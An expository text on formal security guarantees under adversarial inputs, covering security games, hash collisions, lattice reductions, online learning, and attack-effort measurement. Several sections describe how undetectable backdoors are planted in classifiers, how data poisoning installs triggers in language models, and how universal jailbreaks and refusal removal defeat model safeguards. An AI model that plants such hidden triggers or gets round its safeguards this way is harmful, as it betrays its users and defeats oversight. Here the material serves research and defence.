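Someone also has to guarantee that the noise is new on each attempt and that the attacker can't predict it. If the dial always lands 37 positions too far to the right, the attacker can learn this and aim 37 positions to the left. He can't correct for an error that is new each time, but he can keep trying, so the specification also needs a limit on attempts. A defender who adds the noise can control and test it, but one who relies on vibration or a cheap printer has to show that an attacker can't get a steadier dial or a better printer.

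## Security against every efficient attacker

An attacker may be unable to find a failing input even if he knows that one exists and could type it in. The British bank's cash machines failed because nothing tied a card's PIN to its account number. Suppose the bank computes a 128-bit code from each card's account number, its encrypted PIN and a secret key, and stores the code on the card. A card with a stranger's account number, the thief's own encrypted PIN and the matching code would still fool the machine. The thief still has his encoder and wants the money, but without the key he can't work out the code. The argument's third premise, that the chooser can find a failing input, is now false, but the other three still hold.

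### Security games

Cryptographers state such claims as *security games*, imaginary contests between an attacker and a *challenger* who runs the system honestly. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes a typical game. The challenger generates the keys, the attacker makes permitted kinds of queries, and the attacker wins if its final answer meets a fixed condition.

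In a game for the bank's cards, the thief may request the code for any combination of account number and PIN. He wins by producing a correct code for a combination he has not requested. Real thieves would have fewer opportunities, so a guarantee that holds in the game also holds against them.

The attacker's *advantage* is how much more often he wins than he would by guessing blindly. In a common game for encryption, he names two messages, the challenger encrypts one at random, and he guesses which. An attacker who is right 51% of the time has an advantage of one percentage point. In the card game, a blind guess almost never wins, so the advantage is almost equal to his probability of winning.

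A concrete security claim says that every attacker who runs for at most time t and makes at most q queries has an advantage of at most ε. Suppose the bank picks its 128-bit key uniformly at random, and the thief can do no better than test keys one at a time. He can do this at home by checking which key produces the code on his own card. After 2⁶⁰ guesses, the probability that he has found the key is

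2⁶⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁸,

or about one in 3 × 10²⁰. At a billion guesses a second, this would take him more than 36 years.

Each extra bit of key halves that probability, because a wrong guess gives no hint about which bits are wrong. The gate with independent checks was much weaker because the attacker could see which check had stopped him.

The claim assumes that nothing works much better than guessing. A few genuine cards would almost certainly give the thief enough information to identify the key, since only one key is likely to match them all, but he doesn't have enough computing power to find it. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key. Garg, Jha and colleagues point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) that the same is true of every encryption method that uses a short key for much longer messages.

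Theorists often avoid specific numbers by introducing a *security parameter* λ, such as the length of the key. An attacker is *efficient* if it is a program, possibly randomized, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. A probability is *negligible* if it eventually falls below 1/λᶜ for every constant c. For example, 2^−λ is negligible, but λ⁻¹⁰ is not. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) notes that a negligible probability stays negligible when multiplied by a polynomial, so an efficient attacker can't make it significant by repeating the attack. But a negligible bound may be useless for keys of practical length. The function 2^(1000−λ) is also negligible, but it exceeds 1 for any key shorter than 1,000 bits.

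### What the probability is over

A security claim is a probabilistic specification. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025), a paper on cryptography and game theory, notes that such claims accept a tiny chance of a successful attack, so a thief who guesses the key on his first try wouldn't disprove the bank's claim. The probability is over the challenger's random choices, including the key, and any random choices the attacker makes. It doesn't average over inputs, because the attacker chooses them, or over attackers, because the bound must hold for every attacker within the resource limit.

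The attacker's program must be fixed before the challenger draws the key, because for any particular key, some program has that key written into it and wins every time. Universal hashing also relies on a random choice made after the attacker's program is fixed, but its guarantee can fail once the attacker sees answers. A security game accounts for those answers.

### Collisions that nobody knows

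This kind of definition can be impossible to meet when a system has no key. SHA-512 is a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a 512-bit fingerprint. A *collision* is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints. So there is a short, fast program that prints one, since it only needs to contain the two files.

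The statement "no efficient program finds a collision in SHA-512" is therefore false. The blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains that people who call SHA-512 collision-resistant mean that nobody knows such a program. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) argues that this meaning can't serve directly as a mathematical definition.

The usual solution is to define a family of hash functions and pick one with a random public key. A program can contain a collision for one key, but a program containing a collision for each of 2¹²⁸ keys would be impossibly long. A family can still be insecure. In an example from lecture slides by the cryptographer Mihir Bellare, the fingerprint of a number x is its remainder after division by the key K, so anyone who sees K knows that x and x + K collide.

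Rogaway objects that keyed definitions don't describe the functions people use. The US standards agency NIST published SHA-1 as a single function and never indicated that it had drawn the function at random from a family. Rogaway proposes theorems that show how to turn any known attack into a known collision.

For example, many signature schemes sign a file's fingerprint instead of the whole file. Suppose someone has a method of forging a signature on a new file. If the file's fingerprint matches that of a file the owner has already signed, the forger has found a collision. Otherwise, the forger has signed a new fingerprint, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. The proof must show explicitly how to turn the forging method into one of these two attacks. Proving only that a collision-finding program exists if a forging program does would be useless, because a collision-finding program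 always exists.

The security of a hash function without a key is thus a claim about what people know. The claim can be well founded, but it has no probability attached, and one published collision would end the security for every user at once.

### Why random keys must be hard to break

A random key protects its owner only if almost all keys are hard to break. Average difficulty matters here because the defender, not the attacker, generates the key. *Worst-Case Complexity, Average-Case Complexity and Lattice Problems* (Ajtai, 1998) notes that the problems researchers assume to be hard are usually hard only in the worst case, which is not enough for cryptography.

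RSA, a widely used encryption system, is insecure if someone can factor the large number in its public key. Cai and Cusick (1999) point out that even a proof that no efficient program can factor every number would not guarantee that a particular user's key is hard to factor, because the hard numbers might be rare.

A *worst-case to average-case reduction* closes this gap by turning any instance of a problem into random instances. We can illustrate the idea with System A, which always fails on one of its million inputs. Suppose its inputs are the numbers from 0 to 999,999, and its job is to multiply each by a fixed number a and keep the last six digits. To get the answer for x:

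1. Pick a random input r.
2. Ask System A for the answers to r and to x + r, dropping any seventh digit of the sum.
3. Subtract the first answer from the second, adding a million if the result is negative.

Since a(x + r) − ar = ax, the result is correct unless one of the two questions is the bad input. Each question on its own is equally likely to be any of the million inputs. The procedure therefore fails with probability at most two in a million for every x, including the bad input, as long as the attacker can't predict r. This turns a low average failure rate into a low failure rate for every input, but it works only because the correct answers follow a simple rule.

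Cryptographers use the same reasoning in reverse. If a program that solves random instances could be used to solve every instance, and some instances are hard, then random instances must be hard too. Ajtai found a reduction of this kind for *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in a space that can have hundreds of dimensions. In *Generating Hard Instances of the Short Basis Problem*, he shows how to generate random lattices in which any efficient program has at most a small probability of finding a short step from one point to another, provided that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

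*Collision-Free Hashing from Lattice Problems* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi, 1996) used essentially the same construction to build a family of hash functions. An efficient program that found collisions for randomly chosen functions in this family would solve the worst cases of those lattice problems. According to the survey *Lattice-based Cryptography*, almost all other cryptography relies on average-case assumptions.

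Researchers have not been able to do this for every hard problem. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022) reports several barriers to such reductions for NP-complete problems, which include many well-known scheduling and routing problems. Even Ajtai's guarantee is conditional, because nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

### Using cryptography to protect a classifier

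Garg and colleagues define a security game for classifiers. The challenger trains a classifier and draws a test example at random. The attacker sees the example, can query the classifier, and may change a limited number of the example's bits. The attacker wins if the classifier mislabels the altered example without flagging it as tampered with. The classifier is computationally robust if no efficient attacker wins much more often than a stated rate, such as the classifier's ordinary error rate.

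Garg and colleagues then construct a task for which a classifier is robust only in this sense. They start with any classifier that small changes can fool and attach a short *digital signature* to each input, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid.

Altered inputs with valid signatures that fool the classifier still exist. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find the signatures by trial and error, but an efficient attacker can't if the signature scheme is secure. Each example also includes its own public key, encoded so redundantly that an attacker can't replace it with his own without exceeding the permitted number of changes.

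This protection comes from the signatures, not from anything the classifier has learned. It could help if a trusted camera signs its pictures and an attacker alters them later. It wouldn't help against a sticker on a road sign, because the camera would sign a picture that already shows the sticker. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect classifiers on natural tasks such as recognizing images.

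They also prove a partial converse. Suppose a program can efficiently generate a task's examples, and attackers with unlimited computing power do significantly better than efficient ones. Then a program can also generate puzzles that almost always have solutions but that no efficient program can solve. A classifier therefore can't have this kind of protection unless some problem is hard on average.

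### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography can also protect an attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a *backdoor*, a way to change the classifier's decision on any application by making a slight change to the application. It could then sell approvals by telling applicants which digits of the requested amount to change.

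One construction adds a signature check to an existing classifier. The new classifier treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the decision. Assuming the signature scheme is secure, no efficient program without the secret key can find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The bank's accuracy tests would therefore give the same results for both, even though every application has a slightly altered version that triggers the backdoor.

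Someone who reads this classifier's code might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give another construction, for a simple network with one layer of random features. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data but replaces the program's random numbers with specially constructed ones. If certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even someone who can see all the weights and training data can't efficiently distinguish the result from an honestly trained network.

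This backdoor is easier to steal because the company activates it by adding the same secret pattern to every input. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to recover the pattern, then reuse it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both undetectable to someone who sees the weights and impossible for others to reuse. They also don't show that the random-feature backdoor would survive further training.

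Their results limit what tests of a finished model can prove. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers that small changes to the input can't fool. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in those classifiers, any efficient test that accepts the honest ones will accept the backdoored ones almost as often. The bank could instead check how the company trained the classifier, but it would also have to verify the source of the random numbers used in training.

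The defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this using the same idea as the repair of System A. To classify an input chosen by an attacker, the method queries the model on random inputs that look like ordinary ones, then combines the answers. Adding a little noise to the attacker's input would not be enough, because whoever built the model could have corrupted its answers to all the nearby inputs. The method works only if the correct answers at least approximately follow a known kind of rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody knows such a rule for predicting whether a loan applicant will repay or for deciding whether a text is harmful.

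An attacker who can only tamper with training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who installs a secret trigger rule by adding labelled examples to the training data. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. So if a rule is too hard for an efficient defender to learn, it is also too hard to install this way.

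Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was based on a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance. But the proof assumes the defender has representative examples of triggered and ordinary inputs, and finding triggered inputs may be the hardest part in practice. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who change the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as the loan company did.

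### What language models lack

Some properties of language models do fit a cryptographic definition. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) considers hidden statistical marks that let the holder of a secret key identify a model's text. Its security game has a randomly drawn key and an exact rule for who wins. The attacker chooses the model's output distribution and tries to distinguish marked text from ordinary text. The scheme meets the definition if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible.

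Refusing harmful requests is harder to define. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, propose a general security game for AI systems. They assume a rule φ that says whether a result is acceptable for a given prompt and context. A system is p-complete if, for every efficient program that supplies prompts without seeing the trained model, the result is acceptable with probability at least p. The attacker's advantage is

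Pr[the attacker causes an unacceptable result] − (1 − p).

If p is 99% and an attacker causes an unacceptable result 60% of the time, the attacker's advantage is 59 percentage points. A small advantage is reassuring only if p is high. A program can supply a well-known jailbreak without seeing the model, so if that jailbreak usually works, p has to be low.

The definition also doesn't specify φ. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for such general systems. An answer can be correct but useless, as when an assistant says that your next meeting is the one after your current meeting. Villa and colleagues prove that a system can combine a component that proposes answers with one that filters them, but the theorem assumes that both components are already secure for their parts of φ. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*,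 Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient external filter can reliably block harmful prompts for some specially constructed models.

Even with an exact φ, a security proof would have to show that an attacker must solve a hard problem to make the model fail. A program that breaks Ajtai's construction can also be used to solve lattice problems that experts have been unable to solve efficiently, but a program that writes successful jailbreaks is not known to help solve any such problem. Nasr and colleagues broke the twelve defences they tested with ordinary search methods and human ingenuity.

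A released model usually has no secret key either. If some text reliably makes it fail, a short program can print that text, just as one can print a collision in SHA-512. Confidence in the model then depends on nobody knowing such a text, and people have found such texts for many models.

Part of a system can still have an exact definition of failure and rely on a computationally hard problem for its security. Suppose an AI agent can pay a bill only if the payment order carries the user's digital signature, created on a separate device. Failure means that a payment goes through without a valid signature. If the signature scheme and the code that checks signatures are secure, nothing the agent reads can cause this. But an attacker might still get the agent to present a fraudulent bill that the user signs, which this definition would not count as a failure.

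## Measuring security by the attacker's effort

Most systems have no proof that breaking them requires solving a hard problem, but breaking them usually still takes effort. If a locksmith opens one safe in 20 minutes and another in six hours, the buyer learns something useful about both, even though the locksmith has proved nothing. Security engineers have tried to turn such observations into a measure of how much work an attacker must do to find a failing input, accepting that one exists.

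### From time to effort

Reliability engineers treat the time until a machine's next failure as a random quantity. They can then state, for example, the probability that it will run for 1,000 hours without failing. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, proposed doing the same for attacks. Time is the wrong variable here, they argued, because a weak system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. They replaced it with E, the effort attackers spend before the next breach. The *security function*

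R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. The *hazard rate* is h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E. It measures how likely the next unit of effort is to cause a breach, given that the effort so far has not.

In the simplest case the hazard rate is a constant λ, and R(e) = exp(−λe). If a breach takes 100 hours on average, the system has a 90% chance of withstanding 10 hours of attack, a 37% chance of withstanding 100 hours, and less than a one in 20,000 chance of withstanding 1,000 hours.

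Effort includes money, equipment, experience and time spent studying another copy of the system, as well as time spent on the attack itself. It is also a better measure than time alone for some attacks. A bribe takes little time to offer, and its chance of success depends on its size. Someone who hides malicious code in a program does nearly all the work before the program's owner starts using it.

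Predicting how many breaches will happen next year requires both the security function and a model of how much effort attackers will make. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left out that model because attackers' effort depends on the system's surroundings. They considered resistance to a given effort more naturally a property of the system.

### Questions the proposal left open

A constant hazard rate makes sense for software in ordinary use, because the inputs come from roughly the same distribution every day. Attackers don't draw their inputs from a fixed distribution. They try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard rate should fall as those ideas run out. But they also learn from their failures, which should make the rate rise.

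Password guessing is a simple example of a success rate that rises with the attacker's effort. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible passwords and the attacker never repeats a guess. The first guess has a one in 1,000 chance of working. After 900 failures, the next has a one in 100 chance. The owner sees a long record without a breach, even though the attacker needs at most 100 more guesses. Littlewood and colleagues note that the attacker could also sell the list of failed guesses.

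The two tendencies might roughly cancel, in which case a constant rate would be a fair approximation. It might also be that no amount of effort will work, and then R(e) levels off above zero. Littlewood and colleagues thought only experiments could settle such questions.

Littlewood and colleagues also treat R(e) as a degree of belief, because a system's owner and its attacker will usually assign different probabilities to the same breach. The owner may know where the system is weak but not which attacks will come, while the attacker knows which attacks he will try but not what they will do. To an attacker who already knows a flaw, the breach is hardly random and takes only the work of carrying it out.

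For this reason, E counts only the first breach through each flaw. Suppose an attacker spends 100 hours finding a flaw and breaching the system through it, then repeats the breach 99 times at six minutes each. The average is 1.1 hours per breach, which is far from the time taken by either the first breach or each repeat.

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that a hundred people who spend an hour each attacking a system are as dangerous as one person who spends a hundred hours. The two would be equally dangerous if all attackers succeeded independently at the same constant rate λ, because the probability of no breach after efforts e₁, …, eₙ would be exp(−λ(e₁ + … + eₙ)), which depends only on the total effort. But the hundred people may all try the same few well-known tricks, while the one person exhausts those on the first day and starts inventing new ones.

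### Thirteen students and a computer network

In February 1993, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden began what they believed was the first experiment of this kind, working with two of the researchers behind the proposal. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes how they invited final-year students to attack 22 Unix workstations and a shared file server that other people were using as normal. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. They had to report their effort and what they gained from it.

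Over seven weeks, 13 students sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first days. About two-thirds of the attacks used standard methods. Nine students gained full control of a workstation by restarting it in a maintenance mode, and seven of them went on to take over the whole system. One student used a publicly available program to record keystrokes and collected 28 passwords, including the system owner's. The owner noticed very little of this. Some students were disappointed that breaking in was so easy and stopped taking part.

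The experiment produced plenty of breaches but no usable measure of effort. Some students counted only their time at the keyboard and left out planning and reading. Some worked on several attacks at once and could not divide their hours between them. The students also disagreed about what counted as a breach, so the same result could appear as one breach, two or none.

Better forms might have fixed some of this, but combining different kinds of effort was harder. One password-guessing program, written by someone else, ran for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations and found seven passwords. That is roughly 75 machine-hours per password, with little human work while it ran. Olovsson and colleagues could not say how to convert this into the same unit as an afternoon spent reading manuals. They also had no way to measure a student's skill.

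After further experiments, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) proposed in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* that attackers go through three phases: learning about the system, trying standard attacks, and inventing new ones. Breaches are likely only in the second phase. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach in the learning phase to luck.

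In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard rate predicts, and Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability methods might apply. But that rate describes how quickly students work through known attacks. An owner who has blocked those attacks needs the rate for the third phase, when breaches are rare and provide little data.

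Even if each system had a constant breach rate, the rate across a group of systems would not be constant. Suppose a tenth of systems contain an easy flaw that takes 10 hours to find on average, the rest take 1,000 hours, and the attacker can't tell which kind he faces. The chance of a breach in the next hour starts at about 1.1% and falls to about 0.1% after 50 hours without success, because a system that has held out that long is probably one of the harder ones. Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen, in *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, use a similar mixture for a component that may contain hidden malicious code. They consider constant rates often unrealistic where people cause the faults. Their method can approximate any distribution as closely as desired, but someone still has to supply the distribution.

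In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel surveyed 90 papers on measuring security, published between 1981 and 2008. He found little evidence that the measures hold for systems in operation, because hardly anyone had compared them with real data. Many of the papers borrowed assumptions from other fields without testing whether they applied to attackers.

### Points for attack potential

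Organizations have to certify products without a theory of effort, so the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, uses a scoring table. Evaluators look for ways to break a product and estimate the *attack potential* each one requires. They assign points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product's design, access to the product, and equipment an attacker would need. The total determines a band, from basic to beyond high.

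Under version 3.1 of the evaluation manual, an attack gets 6 points if it requires an expert, 4 if it takes up to a month, and 4 if it requires specialized equipment. An attack that meets all three conditions but needs no secret knowledge or special access gets 14 points, which is in the moderate band. An attack that an untrained person could carry out in five months with ordinary tools gets 15 points, all for time, and is in the same band.

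The table answers the Chalmers researchers' question about combining different kinds of effort, but its weights are a convention. Nobody has measured whether an expert's skill is worth as much as a month and a half of work. With the convention, two laboratories can score an attack in a similar way, and they have to record what the attack required. The score is not a probability, and it covers only attacks the evaluators thought of.

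### Hours needed to break AI safeguards

Testers of language models have begun to report the attacker's effort as well as attack success rates. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The Institute looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for the first model and over seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. The two attacks worked about equally well.

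Success rates for the two finished attacks would have hidden this difference. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so whether an expert can break a model no longer distinguishes it from the others, but the number of hours it takes still does.

Progress has been uneven. Some recent models could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. The same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. Models with downloadable weights were especially vulnerable, because anyone can remove their trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring program with little effort. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into their defences.

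Developers also count the hours that paid testers spend attacking their models. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype of its safeguards. In early 2025, it reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to find one and that none had succeeded. In a week-long public test of a later version, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and one found a universal jailbreak.

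If successes came at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without one would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one per 1,000 hours. But the participants in the first test spent only about 16 hours each on average, and the calculation is valid only if many short attacks are equivalent to one long one, which Littlewood and colleagues doubted. The result is much weaker evidence of what a small team could do by working on the problem for 1,000 hours.

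### Shared, automated and overlooked attacks

The Institute's 10-minute attack used a flaw that was already public. The figure includes the time the expert took to find and apply it, but not the time its discoverer spent. For the second model, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, so the 40-fold increase partly reflects the difference between reusing an attack and inventing one. This is still progress for a defender, since a model that resists every published attack is safer than one that doesn't. But the advantage lasts only while the new attack stays private. If its inventor shares it with 1,000 people, the seven hours of work average about 25 seconds per person.

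Smart card evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. A report on a language model could do the same. The effort of finding an attack matters most when every attacker has to start from scratch, and the effort of repeating it matters most once someone has published instructions.

Automation changes the cost of an attack even when the system stays the same. The Chalmers students' password guesser replaced human hours with machine hours, and Nasr and colleagues used trained language models to write attacks on the defences they tested. An estimate in expert hours can go out of date when a better attack program appears. Money is a more durable unit because it can measure both labour and computing, and the system's owner can compare the cost of an attack with what a breach is worth to the attacker. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert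 time cost $1,400, which might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group.

The measured effort also depends on the attacker's skill and on luck. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack. If the effort needed is exponentially distributed, a single breach after seven hours is consistent with an average anywhere from two hours to about 280, at 95% confidence. Under the same assumption, the times for two equally secure systems, each tested once, would differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison out of 20. The Institute's comparison rests on both the hours and the new kind of attack that the second model required, but repeated tests by several experts would strengthen it.

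A successful attack shows, without any theory of randomness, that someone with those skills, tools and information could break the system with that much effort. A failed attack does not set a lower limit on the effort needed, because an easier method may exist that nobody tried. Seven hours is therefore an upper limit on the effort a comparable expert would need for a first breach, and it would be a mistake to publish it as the system's "strength". Comparisons between systems are safer than the absolute figures, provided that the same people attack both with the same tools and definition of success.

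The attacker's effort is also a more informative measure when the defender can repair the system. Suppose the developer of a hosted model finds and fixes each universal jailbreak within a week, and each new one takes seven hours of expert work to develop. An attacker who wants uninterrupted access then needs about one day of expert work every week. If safeguards raise the figure to 70 hours, he needs two experts working full time. With a downloadable model, the developer can't repair the copies people already have, so the attacker only has to develop a jailbreak once and can use it for as long as he keeps his copy.

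## Guarantees for any sequence of inputs

A designer can also accept all four premises and offer a different guarantee. Some spam will get past any given filter, and spammers can send whatever they like, test messages until one gets through, and profit when it does. Even so, the designer of a filter that keeps learning can guarantee that, over a long period, it will do almost as well as the best of a given set of filtering rules, whatever messages arrive. The designer still can't guarantee that the next message has only a small chance of being misclassified.

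*Online learning* is the study of programs that make such promises. In each round the learner makes a decision, suffers a loss, and uses the result to adjust its later decisions. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts the weather, which is uncertain but doesn't work against the forecaster, with spam, which its senders deliberately change to defeat the filter. The learner's *regret* after T rounds is

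regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the best fixed rule,

where the best rule is the one with the lowest total loss in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round approaches zero.

### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose a learner can choose among N rules, and each rule's loss in each round is between 0 and 1. An obvious strategy is to follow the rule with the lowest total loss so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple sequence that defeats this strategy. One rule has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while the other has losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round on, the leading rule always has a loss of 1 in the next round it is followed. After a million rounds, each rule's total loss is about 500,000, but the learner's is nearly a million.

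The Hedge algorithm changes its preferences more gradually and picks at random. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives these steps:

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick a rule at random with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. After the round, multiply each rule's weight by e^(−η·loss), where η is a small positive number, the learning rate.

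To bound the regret, we can track the total weight, which starts at N. Let h be the learner's expected loss in a round. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that the round multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηh + η²/8). If H is the learner's total expected loss, the total weight after T rounds is therefore at most N·e^(−ηH + η²T/8). It is also at least the best rule's own weight, e^(−ηL), where L is that rule's total loss. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

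H − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

expected regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For 100 rules and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,517, or 0.0015 per round. The learning rate is about 0.006, so a rule loses 0.6% of its weight each time it makes a mistake with a loss of 1. A rule that has made 1,000 more such mistakes than another has about 1/430 of the other's weight.

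This argument holds wherever the losses come from. It holds even if an attacker chooses them knowing the algorithm, the current weights and every past choice, as long as he can't predict the next random pick.

No algorithm can do much better than Hedge. If every rule's loss in every round is a fair coin flip, any learner loses 500,000 on average over a million rounds. The luckiest of 100 such rules loses about 1,250 less than that, so the learner's expected regret is about 1,250. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (Orabona, 2015) proves a lower bound of this kind that approaches Hedge's upper bound when there are many rules and rounds.

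Protection against the worst sequence increases regret when the data are easy. If losses are random and one rule is better than the rest on average, the regret of following the leader stops growing, because other rules overtake the best one only a limited number of times. Hedge's regret typically keeps growing with √T. De Rooij and colleagues designed an algorithm, FlipFlop, that alternates between the two strategies and keeps its regret within a constant factor of the better one's.

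Hedge also needs to be given the loss of every rule, including the rules it didn't follow. A spam filter can calculate these losses if users report the spam they receive and check the messages it blocked. If the learner sees only the result of its own choice, it can guarantee regret on the order of √(T·N), or 10,000 in this example. If nobody notices an attack, the learner doesn't see even the result of its own choice.

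### Random points and chosen points on a line

Hedge's bound depends on the number of rules, but many useful sets of rules are infinite. Suppose a valve opens at or above some unknown pressure between 0 and 1, and a learner has to predict whether it will open at each pressure in a sequence of tests. Each possible cutoff is a rule, so there are infinitely many rules.

If the pressures are independent random draws, this is easy. The learner can be wrong only when a new pressure falls between the highest pressure at which the valve has stayed shut and the lowest at which it has opened. Such a pressure is the closest so far on its side of the cutoff, which happens on test t with probability at most 2/t. Adding this up over a million tests gives fewer than 28 mistakes on average, whatever distribution the pressures come from.

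Now suppose an opponent picks the pressures and reports the results. The first test is at 0.5. If the learner predicts that the valve will open, the opponent reports that it stayed shut, and the next test is at 0.75. Otherwise, the opponent reports that it opened, and the next test is at 0.25. By halving the remaining interval each time, the opponent makes the learner wrong in every round, yet some cutoff always fits all the reports. If the learner follows a fixed program, the opponent can even work out all its predictions beforehand and build a valve with a suitable cutoff, instead of making up results during the game. If the learner predicts at random, the opponent can pick each result by a coin flip, which makes the learner wrong half the time on average, and some cutoff still fits.

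Two measures of a set of rules capture this difference. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cutoffs, because no cutoff makes the valve open at a lower pressure and stay shut at a higher one. The *Littlestone dimension* is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on any deterministic learner while at least one rule fits every result. It is infinite for cutoffs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) explains that the VC dimension determines how many mistakes to expect on random inputs, and the Littlestone dimension how many to expect on the worst inputs.

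The figure is infinite only if the opponent can set the pressure with unlimited precision. If the gauge has only N settings, there are N + 1 possible cutoffs, and *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) shows that the Littlestone dimension is log₂(N + 1), rounded down. That is 19 for a million settings and 64 for a 64-bit number. A learner can keep its mistakes within this limit by always predicting whatever most of the remaining cutoffs predict, so that each mistake eliminates at least half of them. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) describes Littlestone's general version, which predicts whichever answer would leave the set of rules with the larger Littlestone dimension.

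Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, calculated the exact number of mistakes for rules with two cutoffs, such as an alarm that sounds when a reading falls inside a certain band. With a million possible readings, their formula gives 38 mistakes. The natural strategy is to wait for a reading that sets off the alarm, then search for each end of the band separately. For about half of the numbers of possible readings below 100,000, an opponent can force this strategy to make one more mistake than the minimum. They also give a learner that is optimal against an opponent, but it makes more mistakes on average than this strategy when the readings are random.

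### What a little noise restores

The halving attack requires increasingly precise inputs. A smooth attacker can't choose inputs that precisely, because he picks only a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times the uniform density. Suppose σ is 0.01 and the learner has narrowed the cutoff to an interval one millionth long. The attacker can then give the next pressure at most a one in 10,000 chance of falling inside that interval.

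*Online Learning* (2011) proposed a general model of online learning with noisy inputs and used cutoffs as an example. *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (2020) gave regret bounds that depend on the bracketing number instead of the Littlestone dimension. However, the bracketing number can be infinite even when the VC dimension is small. The paper left open whether adaptive smooth attackers could defeat some set of rules with a finite VC dimension, and Haghtalab and colleagues later proved that they can't.

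The proof starts by replacing the infinite set of rules with a finite list. For the valve, the list could be a million evenly spaced cutoffs. Any other cutoff disagrees with the nearest one on the list only for pressures in an interval at most half a millionth long. With σ = 0.01, the attacker can hit a given interval of that length an average of about 50 times in a million rounds. Hedge's regret against the best cutoff on the list is at most about 2,630, so the approximation adds little by comparison.

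The best cutoff in hindsight depends on which pressures came up, and an adaptive attacker can make later pressures depend on earlier ones. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore have to show that no such interval is likely to collect many points. They do this by comparing a smooth attacker's inputs with uniform random draws. The comparison needs more than a hundred draws for each input when σ is 0.01.

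For a set of rules with VC dimension d, the best achievable regret when no rule has to be perfect is roughly as follows, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors:

| Source of the inputs | Regret |
|---|---|
| Independent random draws | √(T·d) |
| Smooth adaptive attacker | √(T·d·ln(1/σ)) |
| Unrestricted attacker | √(T·Littlestone dimension) |

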